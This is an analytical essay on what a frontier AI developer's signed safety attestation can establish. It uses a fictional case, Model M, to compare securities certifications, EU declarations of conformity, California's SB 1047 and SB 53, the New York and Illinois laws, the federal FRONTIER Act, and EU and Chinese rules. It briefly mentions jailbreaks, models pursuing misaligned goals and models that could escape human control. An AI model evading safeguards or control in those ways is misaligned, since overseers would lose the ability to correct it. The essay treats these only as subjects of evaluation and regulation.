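# What a Developer's Signed Attestation of Adequate Safety Evaluation Can and Cannot Establish

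## What a signed safety attestation is

A signed safety attestation is a statement in which an AI developer, or a named person acting for it, declares that specified facts about a model's safety are true or that the developer has met specified duties. Lawmakers and regulators have reason to want one version, a statement that the developer's own safety testing was sufficient. Other fields have long used similar documents. Senior officers of companies that file financial reports in the United States have certified those reports since 2002, and manufacturers sign declarations for many products they sell in the European Union.

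### Frontier models, safety evaluations and frameworks

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, but definitions differ. California's 2025 law, Senate Bill 53, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes any later fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts an already trained model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses performance instead, and includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. An efficiently trained model could therefore perform at the frontier and still fall under the California threshold.

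A safety evaluation tests whether a model can cause serious harm or help someone cause it. Testers typically choose a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, have the model attempt it many times, and count the successes.

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, which the California text defines roughly as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Much of a framework consists of if-then commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic would apply a stated security standard and write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing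 misaligned goals to acceptable levels. The same assessment scored Anthropic's plans for developing such assurance at 25% because the commitments lacked concrete detail. A developer can therefore comply fully with a framework that commits it to little.

### The case of Model M

A fictional developer has a new frontier model, Model M. The developer's evaluators give the model a dangerous task 300 times, and it fails every time. One evaluator objects in writing that this is not enough. The chief technology officer then signs a statement to a regulator that the model "was adequately evaluated for catastrophic risk". The developer fine-tunes Model M again over the next two weeks, then releases it.

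Even when nobody is lying, the value of a signed safety attestation depends on who signed it, what it claims, the standard behind the claim, the basis for it, its date and its addressee. The officer certification that US securities regulators adopted in 2002 is a useful comparison because its drafters settled nearly all of these in advance. SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) sets out the original rule.

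The signatory is the person who signs, not the company. Under the SEC rule, the principal executive officer and the principal financial officer each had to sign. Model M's signatory is the chief technology officer, who may well have run none of the 300 attempts and has to rely on people who did.

The claim is what the signatory asserts. The SEC fixed the wording and forbade any change to it, even one that looked inconsequential. The developer of Model M wrote its own sentence, in which it makes a claim about a past evaluation but does not claim that Model M cannot do the dangerous task.

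A claim of this kind needs a standard against which someone could check it. Under SEC rules, company officers certified that the financial information fairly presented the company's condition "in all material respects", a test the SEC deliberately made broader than compliance with accounting rules. A general standard like this can be usable if people have worked out what it means. For Model M, the only standard is the word "adequately", which the developer has not defined.

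The basis of an attestation is the inquiry and records the signatory relies on. Under the SEC's rule, company officers had to certify that they had reviewed the report, designed procedures to bring material information to them, and evaluated those procedures within the 90 days before filing. Model M's statement mentions neither the 300 attempts nor the objection. Even when a developer publishes a number, an outsider often cannot check it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a model refuses 99% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safeguards). To check it, a reader would need the set of jailbreaks, the scoring rubric and the exact version of the model, among other things. The developer typically publishes neither the jailbreaks nor the rubric.

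The date matters more for AI than for most products, because the product keeps changing. Officers certifying SEC filings had to report whether significant changes had followed their evaluation. Model M's statement has no such clause, even though the public gets a different version from the one the evaluators tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings expire automatically when their assumptions stop holding.

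The last element of an attestation is its addressee, the person or body to whom the signatory makes the statement. In this case, the addressee is a regulator. Customers, insurers and journalists may read the same statement and rely on it just as much, without being able to question the signatory.

### Documents that look similar

Different professions use the same terms for opposite things. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, defines an attestation as the issue of a statement that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements. It calls an attestation by the maker a "declaration" and reserves "certification" for independent third parties. The SEC nonetheless calls an officer's statement about the officer's own company a certification. In *AT Section 101*, from the PCAOB, the board that oversees US company auditors, attestation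 means an outside accountant's report on an assertion for which someone else is responsible. Electropedia's *first-party attestation* advises against the term "self-certification" because people confuse it with certification by an outside body. Policy writers still use it for a regime in which the maker declares compliance and may sell without prior government approval.

The practical difference is who bears the loss if the document is wrong.

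| Document | What it is | Who bears the risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | A record of what testers measured and how | Whoever draws a conclusion from it; the testers answer for the measurement |
| Warranty | A seller's promise about the product | The seller, usually even if honest and careful |
| Licence | A government's permission to sell or operate | The public, for a wrong approval, though the holder often stays liable for harm |
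| Outside auditor's opinion | An independent firm's opinion on a company's own statements | Management for the statements, the auditor for the audit, investors for what a sound audit misses |
| Declaration of conformity | A manufacturer's signed statement that a product meets legal requirements | The manufacturer |
| Safety attestation | A developer's signed statement of facts or of duties met | The developer and signatory as far as the wording and the law reach; everyone else beyond that |

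An attestation differs from a warranty, and this is the distinction readers are most likely to miss. According to a note in the ISO/IEC standard, the assurance in an attestation does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. The chief technology officer's statement could still be true even if Model M later helps someone cause a disaster.

An auditor's opinion also guarantees less than many people think. PCAOB's *AS 3101* requires auditors to state in their report that management is responsible for the accounts and that their own responsibility is to express an opinion on them. Auditors examine evidence "on a test basis" (by sampling) and seek reasonable assurance, which the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2022) describes as high but not absolute. Auditors call the difference between this and what the public believes an audit guarantees the "expectations gap". A safety attestation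 can be misread in the same way, and it offers less assurance because no independent party has examined the evidence.

A signed safety attestation most closely resembles a manufacturer's declaration of conformity. Under the model rules that the European Union adopted in 2008, the manufacturer carries out the required assessment or has it carried out, keeps the technical file, and signs a form that identifies the product, the standards applied, the date, and the signer's name and function. By drawing up the declaration, the manufacturer assumes responsibility for the product's compliance and must keep the document up to date. This commits the manufacturer to much more than the Model M statement commits its developer to. The declaration covers the product itself, whereas the chief technology officer's sentence covers a past evaluation, and the manufacturer can normally cite published technical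 standards.

### Why a regulator would ask for a signature

The main reason is that the developer knows more than the state does. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a government that has to act on thin evidence while companies hold much of the technical expertise. The government may entrench bad policy if it makes rules too early and leave people exposed if it makes them too late. The approach in the paper lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check. The European Union similarly judged that a manufacturer of ordinary goods, who knows the design in detail, is best placed to assess it.

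Economists call this imbalance information asymmetry, and a notice in the Federal Register (2017) describes independent audits of company accounts as a way to reduce it. A developer's signature does not reduce it in the same way, because the regulator receives the developer's claim but not the evidence, unless records come with it. Business customers are in a similar position. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that frontier developers do not currently give customers safety cases for their models (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), although customers could build on them.

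A signature also makes a particular person answerable. This may add little, since the SEC itself acknowledged in 2002 that officers who signed company reports were already responsible for what was in them. The new certification requirement also involved little work. For a foreign company's annual report, the SEC estimated five extra hours, which it described as the burden of "reading and thinking critically" about the document. But the rule also required companies to maintain procedures that carried important information up to the officers who signed, and this duty probably mattered more. An equivalent duty at Model M's developer would have created a procedure through which the evaluator's objection could have reached the chief technology officer.

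Requiring a signature also creates records. People who have to sign will want documents to support what they sign, and a regulator can require them to keep those documents. The European model rules oblige manufacturers to keep their technical documentation for a set period and to hand it over on a reasoned request, so investigators can consult it after an accident.

Finally, an attestation does not delay a release. The developer can sell as soon as it signs, whereas a licence makes it wait for an official to decide. This appeals to governments that want the industry to move quickly, but it is also the weakest part of the case for attestation. The European Union gives lawmakers a range of procedures to match to the level of risk. In the least stringent, the manufacturer does everything, while in stricter ones an outside body examines the design or tests the product. By that logic, a risk of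 mass casualties calls for one of the stricter procedures. Brundage and colleagues add that frontier developers are competing on speed while judging their own safety, and that safety teams come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. The best reply is that outside assessment of frontier AI is still young, so a government that insisted on it for every release might wait a long time or get a poor check. That is a reason to start with attestations, but a much weaker reason to keep relying on them alone.

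### Four things a reader might infer

A regulatory official who reads the signed statement about Model M might conclude that the developer ran the tests, that the tests were good enough, that Model M is safe, or that the chief technology officer believed the statement. These are separate claims, and different evidence bears on each.

Logs can show whether the developer ran the tests. ISO/IEC reserves the word "verification" for this sort of check, which confirms claims about past events. Someone with access to the logs could count the 300 attempts and confirm that all 300 failed.

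Whether the tests were good enough is a matter of judgement. The logs are evidence, but two competent people can read the same 300 failures and disagree, as two people at Model M's developer did. The attestation records the view of the one with authority to sign it.

The sentence does not claim that Model M is safe, which would be a prediction about how the model will behave in use. Poor testing does not show that the model is dangerous, because a model too weak to perform the dangerous task would pass a good test too. Even good testing does not show that the model is safe, especially since the developer changed it after the evaluators finished.

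Whether the signatory believes the statement is separate from whether it is true. The chief technology officer could sincerely believe it and be wrong, or doubt it and be right by luck. On the SEC's form, each officer explicitly certifies a report's accuracy "based on his or her knowledge". Model M's statement has no such phrase, so a reader cannot tell whether the chief technology officer is vouching for the evaluation itself or only giving an honest opinion of it. The test logs will not help resolve this, but the evaluator's written objection might, once someone establishes whether the chief technology officer had read it before signing.

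## What frontier AI laws and bills make developers state

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement about each of a company's most powerful models, but the governor vetoed it. Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have since relied mainly on published documents and a ban on false statements. A federal bill from July 2026 calls for certifying signatures, but from outside auditors and assessors.

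The table groups the statements developers must make by type of claim. In a claim of fact, the developer reports what it did or found. In a claim of compliance, it states that it met its duties, and in a claim of adequacy, it states that its tests or safeguards were good enough.

| Regime | What the developer must state | Kind of claim | Who signs | To whom and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 draft | That the model has no hazardous capability or, failing that, that the developer met the bill's duties | Adequacy, or compliance | For the annual certification, the chief technology officer or a more senior officer | A new state division; before training or after release, and yearly for models not cleared |
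| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | That it met the bill's duties, with the remaining risk and how the officer checked | Compliance, with adequacy built in | The same officers | Attorney General, within 30 days of release, then yearly |
| California SB 53 | How it manages catastrophic risk, and what its assessments found | Fact | No officer | The public, by release; a state office, usually every three months |
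| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as in California | Fact | The company publishes; Illinois adds an outside auditor | Mainly the public |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Its framework, risk assessments and results | Fact | Lead auditor and lead assessor | The public and the Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | That the system meets the Act's requirements | Compliance | A named person, for the company | Kept ready for the authorities |
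| EU code for general-purpose AI | Why the remaining risks are acceptable | Adequacy | The company | EU AI Office, normally by release |
| China, 2024 technical document | Whether the service meets each security requirement | Compliance | At least three responsible persons | The regulator, before public launch |

### SB 1047, draft by draft

The early drafts of SB 1047 let developers make a claim about the model itself. Under the 8 April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical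 infrastructure, if this would be significantly harder without the model. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

A developer could certify this before training the model. Because there was no model to test yet, the developer had to determine that the planned model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than another model and be no more capable in general. That other model had to either manifestly lack hazardous capabilities or already have a determination of its own. The developer then certified its conclusion, and the basis for it, under penalty of perjury. A developer that made a good-faith error remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and shut the model off until it met the bill's other duties.

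A developer that could not make the determination before training could try again afterward by testing the finished model. If the results were good enough, it would file a certification with its methods and results within 30 days of release.

The determination freed the developer from duties such as building in a full shutdown capability and writing a safety protocol. In effect, the developer decided whether the heavier rules applied to it, and it had a commercial interest in deciding that they did not.

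For a model without a determination, the developer instead needed an annual certification that it had complied with the bill, signed by the chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer. The certification covered the company's conduct, so an officer could truthfully sign it for a dangerous model as long as the company had taken the precautions the bill required.

In the 8 April draft, the perjury wording covered the determination made before training. Another version from that month, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), extended it to the officer's annual certification. The 5 June text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept it in both places but softened the claim about the model. To make that claim, by then called a "limited duty exemption", the developer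 had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one. Under a new definition, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

The exemption was removed later that month. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, lists the removal among amendments meant to clarify and strengthen the bill. Every developer of a covered model would now have to assess the risks, and from 2028 would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing the model. The bill kept its annual certification requirement. The analysis opens with a letter in which current and former AI company employees warn that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The committee did not tie this letter to the exemption,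 but a rule that let companies exempt themselves was open to that criticism.

*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* says that the amendments removed the perjury wording and that the bill creates no new criminal liability. Certifications became "statements of compliance", which the developer would send to the Attorney General. The same amendments narrowed the civil penalties to avoid stakeholders' concerns about premature enforcement, so the most likely reason for dropping perjury is that it had become a political burden. In September, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) included the meaning of perjury among the points that opponents had misrepresented. Perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so an officer who believed a mistaken certification would not have committed it.

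The final bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept the signature and required the signed statement to contain much more. Each statement had to assess the critical harms the model might reasonably cause (mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million, or comparably grave harm) and the risk that the developer's safety protocol would not be enough to prevent them. It also had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed, the testing done to support the statement, and contact details for any third parties the company relied on.

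This was worded as a compliance claim, but it implied a weaker form of the explicit safety claim that had been removed. The same section of the bill required a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it prohibited release if there was such a risk. An officer who attested to compliance with the whole section was therefore also vouching for the care taken in testing and for the absence of unreasonable risk.

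This would have required Model M's chief technology officer to describe the 300 attempts and the materials behind the signature, instead of only writing "adequately evaluated." The document would have been far more useful. If the evaluator's written objection had been missing from those materials, an investigator could later have asked whether the officer had never seen it or had chosen to leave it out. The bill also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests.

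The timing requirement was weaker, because the first statement was due up to 30 days after release and the Attorney General might read it when the public was already using the model. A derivative of a model needed no first statement if the developer had already filed one for the original. If Model M's developer had filed early and then fine-tuned the model for two weeks, and the new version counted as a derivative, the statement about the older version would have sufficed until the next annual one.

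Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them, so the message does not show whether he would have accepted an officer's certification in a different bill.

### State laws that rely on publication

SB 53, which took effect in California in January 2026, drops the signed statement and does not require an officer to sign any of the documents it mandates. Its main section on developers' duties, the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires large frontier developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. Any frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must also publish a transparency report. The report covers basics such as the release date and intended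 uses, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

The section requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model. But a developer could describe its review process at length and publish its test results without stating that the tests were good enough.

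For Model M, a large developer would summarise the evaluation and report that the model failed at the task. The section does not specifically require the developer to mention the evaluator's objection, although omitting it might make the summary misleading.

The ban on false statements also covers statements outside these documents. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make one about its compliance with its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The ban would cover the chief technology officer's statement about Model M even though SB 53 did not require it. California therefore makes the company answerable for what it chooses to claim, but does not require a named signatory or a record of what that person checked.

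Anthropic had proposed something between the two Californian approaches. Its July 2025 transparency proposal called for large developers to publish a safety framework and certify that they were complying with it, and for the law to forbid lying about compliance. SB 53 became law two months later with the prohibition but without the certification. The omission matters most when a developer has departed from its own framework. Under SB 53, the developer can word its transparency report to say little about the lapse. If it had to certify compliance on a fixed date, it would have to admit the lapse, fix it or lie. Even with certification, a regulator would learn little about the adequacy of a developer's safety evaluation if the framework was undemanding.

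New York and Illinois have built on California's model. New York's RAISE Act reached its final form in March 2026 and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states' laws share a core template, and the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two.

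The law firm highlights three Illinois additions: a mandatory independent audit, stronger internal whistleblower reporting, and a ban on local AI regulation. None of these is an officer's attestation. Illinois has instead chosen to have an outsider check the company's compliance each year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the law's general starting date and 1 January 2028 for the audit. Wilson Sonsini (2026) also puts the framework duty at the later date.

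### The FRONTIER Act and the outsider's signature

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In late August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that have not passed will lapse when a new Congress takes over in January 2027.

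The 22 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to make several statements, but it would not require an officer to sign or certify any of them. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model that includes the catastrophic risk assessments for that model and their results. Large developers would also have to publish a framework and regularly send the Commerce Department summaries of the risks from internal use.

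The filing that looks most like a certificate is a disclosure statement, and a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current one on file with the Commerce Department. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety.

Outsiders would sign the certifications. Once a year, an independent auditor would examine whether a large developer had substantially complied with its own framework, and the lead auditor would sign to certify the results. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed assessor to judge whether their frameworks, governance and safeguards were adequate, and to report at least every six months. The assessor's lead partner would certify that the report was accurate and left out nothing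 material, that the firm was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the work followed the regulations.

The partner's certification covers only the report and how the firm produced it, and the judgement of adequacy is inside the report. The partner also signs a separate opinion on whether the developer's response to the recommendations is adequate to reach acceptable risk. The bill defines risk as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This opinion is the closest thing in the bill to a signed attestation of adequacy, and the partner who signs it does not work for the developer.

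Having an independent assessor sign instead has a clear advantage, because the assessor should have no stake in the launch, while Model M's chief technology officer does. The drawback is that the assessor depends on what the company hands over, and no officer has to certify that it has handed over everything relevant. When auditors check company accounts in the United States, they get a signed letter from management to this effect. The FRONTIER Act instead gives assessors a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and requires them to report any material limits on that access. Requiring an officer's signature as well would add little burden and would make it harder for a senior executive to say later that nobody had mentioned the evaluator's objection, though it would not improve the tests.

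The largest developers would also send the Commerce Department a summary of an assessment's findings, along with the assessor's opinion of their response, within 30 days of receiving the assessment. If the assessor later found that something in the developer's summary was no longer accurate, the assessor would have seven days to report this.

The bill's ban on false statements in model reports is narrower than California's. It covers knowingly inaccurate statements and false impressions on the subjects the reports must address. It would not cover a separate letter from the chief technology officer, although other laws on misleading the government might.

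The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers about disclosing catastrophic risk policies and test results. That ban would probably cover a state law requiring officers to attest to their company's safety testing. States could still set rules for their own AI purchases, so a state might be able to demand an attestation as a customer.

### Signatures in Europe and China

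The EU AI Act requires a signature for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, which are a different class of AI from frontier models. The company providing the system must draw up a declaration of conformity stating that it meets the Act's requirements, have a named person sign it on the company's behalf, and keep it available to the authorities for ten years. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

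A model does not need a declaration just because it is a frontier model. If another company built recruitment software on Model M, it would have to sign a declaration for that software, perhaps without having seen the developer's test logs.

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which took effect in August 2025 and which the European Commission gained the power to enforce a year later. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have joined. Under the code, developers of the most capable models give the EU's AI Office a report on each one, normally by the time it goes on the market. In the report, they must justify in detail why the remaining large-scale risks are acceptable, including the safety margins they allowed, and describe foreseeable conditions in which this justification would no longer hold.

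This demands more than anything in SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, because the developer has to argue that its precautions are sufficient. Model M's developer would have to explain why 300 failures support release, and whether the argument still holds after two more weeks of fine-tuning. However, the company is responsible for the report, and the code does not rely on one executive's signature.

China has gone furthest in requiring named people to sign. Companies generally have to complete a security assessment before offering generative AI services to the Chinese public. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document that set out what to assess. If a company did its own assessment, at least three people had to sign the report: its legal representative, the person in charge of the overall assessment, and the person in charge of the legal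 part. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced that document in November 2025 and may have changed the signature rule.

The three signatures covered claims that an inspector could check. The document set pass marks, such as acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of test questions. The questions were mostly about prohibited political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters, and had little bearing on whether a model could help someone cause mass casualties. A pass mark is much easier to write for a chatbot's answers than for the dangerous task that Model M failed 300 times.

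## What "adequate" testing can mean

When Model M's chief technology officer signs that the model "was adequately evaluated for catastrophic risk", the word "adequately" could carry any of four claims:

- The developer followed its own frontier AI framework.
- The evaluation met a standard that someone outside the company set.
- The tests could have detected a hazard of a stated size.
- The remaining risk is acceptable.

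Suppose the framework of Model M's developer tells evaluators to have a model attempt each dangerous task 300 times, and clears the model for release if it never succeeds. The evaluators did this, so the developer followed its framework. Suppose also that a government standard requires developers to test the version they release. The developer did not meet this standard, because it fine-tuned Model M for another two weeks between testing and release.

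Suppose that experts worry about success rates as low as one in 1,000, because a determined user can try thousands of times. A run of 300 attempts would miss a hazard of that size about three times in four. If the released model does succeed at that rate, and nothing limits how often a user can try, few people would call the remaining risk acceptable. Nobody has lied in this case, but the officer's sentence is true only if it means that the developer followed its framework.

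| What "adequately" means | Who sets the standard | Could a third party check it? | Would two competent experts agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer followed its framework | The developer | Yes, with access to the records | Usually, if the framework is specific |
| The evaluation met an outside standard | A regulator, standards body or profession | Yes, once a standard exists | Mostly, if the standard is detailed |
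| The tests could detect a hazard of a stated size | Whoever chooses the size | The arithmetic, yes; the testers' skill and effort, only in part | On the arithmetic, yes; on the rest, often not |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Whoever may accept risk on the public's behalf; in practice, often the developer | The reasoning, but hardly the answer | Often not |

### How demanding the companies' own standards are

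Whether a developer followed its framework is the easiest of these claims to check, but someone still has to check it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California holds companies to their own commitments but has no systematic way to verify that they keep them, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

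*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* provides the most detailed evidence on how much the frameworks themselves demand. For the paper, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A score of 0% meant no mention and 100% meant exemplary treatment, and commitments worded "we will" scored higher than those worded "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all of it for consistency.

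Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16%, and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which bears directly on what counts as "adequate". Thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Several frameworks also let a company judge its risk relative to its competitors, so standards could fall across the whole industry without any company breaking a commitment.

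The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and the researchers accept that low marks may be natural in such a young field. They read only the frameworks, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. They also scored the presence of a commitment regardless of its quality, so a company could earn credit for a danger threshold that it had set far too high. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third of the twelve companies with 24%. The exact ranking therefore deserves little weight, but scores were low enough overall that "we followed our framework" is a modest claim for most of these companies.

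Later grades appear higher. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, independent experts graded nine companies, using SaferAI's indicators for the section on safety frameworks. In that section, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The difference between the two sets of grades doesn't measure how much the frameworks improved, because the scales differ and Anthropic had rewritten its framework in between. The institute found that several companies had published fuller frameworks, though these sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision-making authority.

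### What accountants have and AI testers lack

Accountants have spent decades working out what "fairly presents", the broad phrase in US corporate officers' certifications, requires. Accounting standards specify, for instance, when a company may count a sale as revenue and how to allow for goods that customers may return. Two accountants can still disagree about a difficult sale, but they work from the same text, and an outsider can redo the calculations. Accountants can also check many of their estimates later, such as how many customers will pay. Developers can't regularly check their estimates of catastrophic risk against outcomes in this way.

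AI testers have no comparable body of rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for a federal law line by line and finds that its central duties depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model could escape human control or speed up its own improvement. Khan finds no agreed method even for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where developers have more testing experience. The proposal would have a federal centre develop the methods later, together with the companies it measures.

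Lawmakers have not agreed on the terms either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a broad consensus on frontier AI rules but continuing disagreement between countries and between US states over key definitions and scope.

The FRONTIER Act would fill only part of this gap. Under the U.S. House text, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks and for outside assessments. Each applicant for an assessor's licence would then propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. Two licensed assessors could therefore both follow the rules, yet test the same model differently and reach different conclusions. That may be sensible while the methods are immature, but it leaves "adequate" with much less shared meaning than "fairly presents".

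### Whether following industry custom is enough

Without an agreed standard, a developer might say that it tested Model M the way other developers test their models. A common practice exists, at least in outline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and that the same principles later informed laws in California and New York.

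An American court dealt with a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed weather reports that would have led a prudent master to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand nonetheless upheld the ruling against the tugs, writing that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices and that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

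The case was easier to decide on its facts than that famous line suggests. Hand noted that tugs had no real custom about radios, since some had them and others did not. A reliable set was also cheap and would have made a difference on this voyage. The case is strong authority that custom does not settle what care requires, but custom is still relevant, and the case helps most where somebody can point to a better precaution that was available.

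Frontier AI companies often omit precautions that some of their peers already take. The median framework scores 18%, but a company could reach 54% by copying its peers' best practices. This is much like Hand's tugboat case, where only a few tugs had radios. The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices would earn 75% and the median company scores 20%. The SaferAI researchers suggest that companies could borrow much of what they lack in governance from banking, aviation and nuclear power. For risk analysis, even the best practices add up to only 39%, possibly because nobody has yet invented the methods. Hand's reasoning applies to a company that ignores an available precaution, but it has much less force when no company has the necessary tool.

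The developer of Model M could have rerun its tests on the final version before release. If that would have taken little time or money, the fact that other developers also test early versions is a poor excuse. The case is harder when no good test exists for a danger and the developer did what everybody does. The developer may well have taken reasonable care, but the officer should still not sign the word "adequately", because the accurate statement would be that nobody knows how to test for this danger adequately.

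ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes building a similar principle into regulation. Government would set minimum standards by its own judgement instead of averaging what companies do, and if one developer proved that a stronger measure works, government could raise the minimum for all developers.

### Detecting a hazard of a stated size

A claim about detection is more useful than a general claim of adequacy because it is specific enough to be shown wrong. The officer might state that the tests would probably have revealed Model M's ability to do the task if the model's success rate were at least one in 100 attempts. A statistician could check the arithmetic, and a regulator could object that a threshold of one in 100 is far too high.

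Statistics alone cannot determine that number. Somebody has to choose it, and the right choice depends on how much harm one success would cause and how many attempts users will make. A low success rate matters more for a model that millions of people can use without limits than for one that a dozen vetted laboratories use under supervision.

The claim also assumes good elicitation, meaning that testers tried to bring out the most the model can do. Thirty attempts by a skilled team with better prompts and tools reveal more than three hundred careless ones. In the SaferAI study, OpenAI scored 90% for explaining why its elicitation methods were thorough enough, while five of the twelve companies scored zero. An outsider would struggle to judge a detection claim from one of those five, and even with full records, two experts might disagree about how much more a determined attacker could get out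 of the model. The evaluator who objected at Model M's developer may have had this in mind.

### When the benefits outweigh the catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act uses the most ambitious meaning of adequacy. Its test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The bill leaves that opinion to an outside assessor, but what would Model M's chief technology officer need to know to sign the same opinion?

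Suppose the developer expects Model M to bring $20 billion of benefits over a year and fears a catastrophe that would do $2 trillion of damage. If we ignore other dangers, the benefits outweigh the risk only if the chance of that catastrophe is below 1% a year. To affirm this, the officer would have to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model, how often it will help them, how many of those will manage the remaining steps, and how many the safeguards will stop. The 300 failed attempts help with only one of these estimates. Careful experts could also easily differ tenfold about the damage, and if it were $20 trillion, the chance would have to be below 0.1%.

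The benefits are no easier to estimate. The definition leaves unclear whether they include the company's profits, or gains that customers would have had from a rival's model anyway. It also gives no method for weighing money against lives. The officer would be estimating all this about the company's own product, shortly before its launch.

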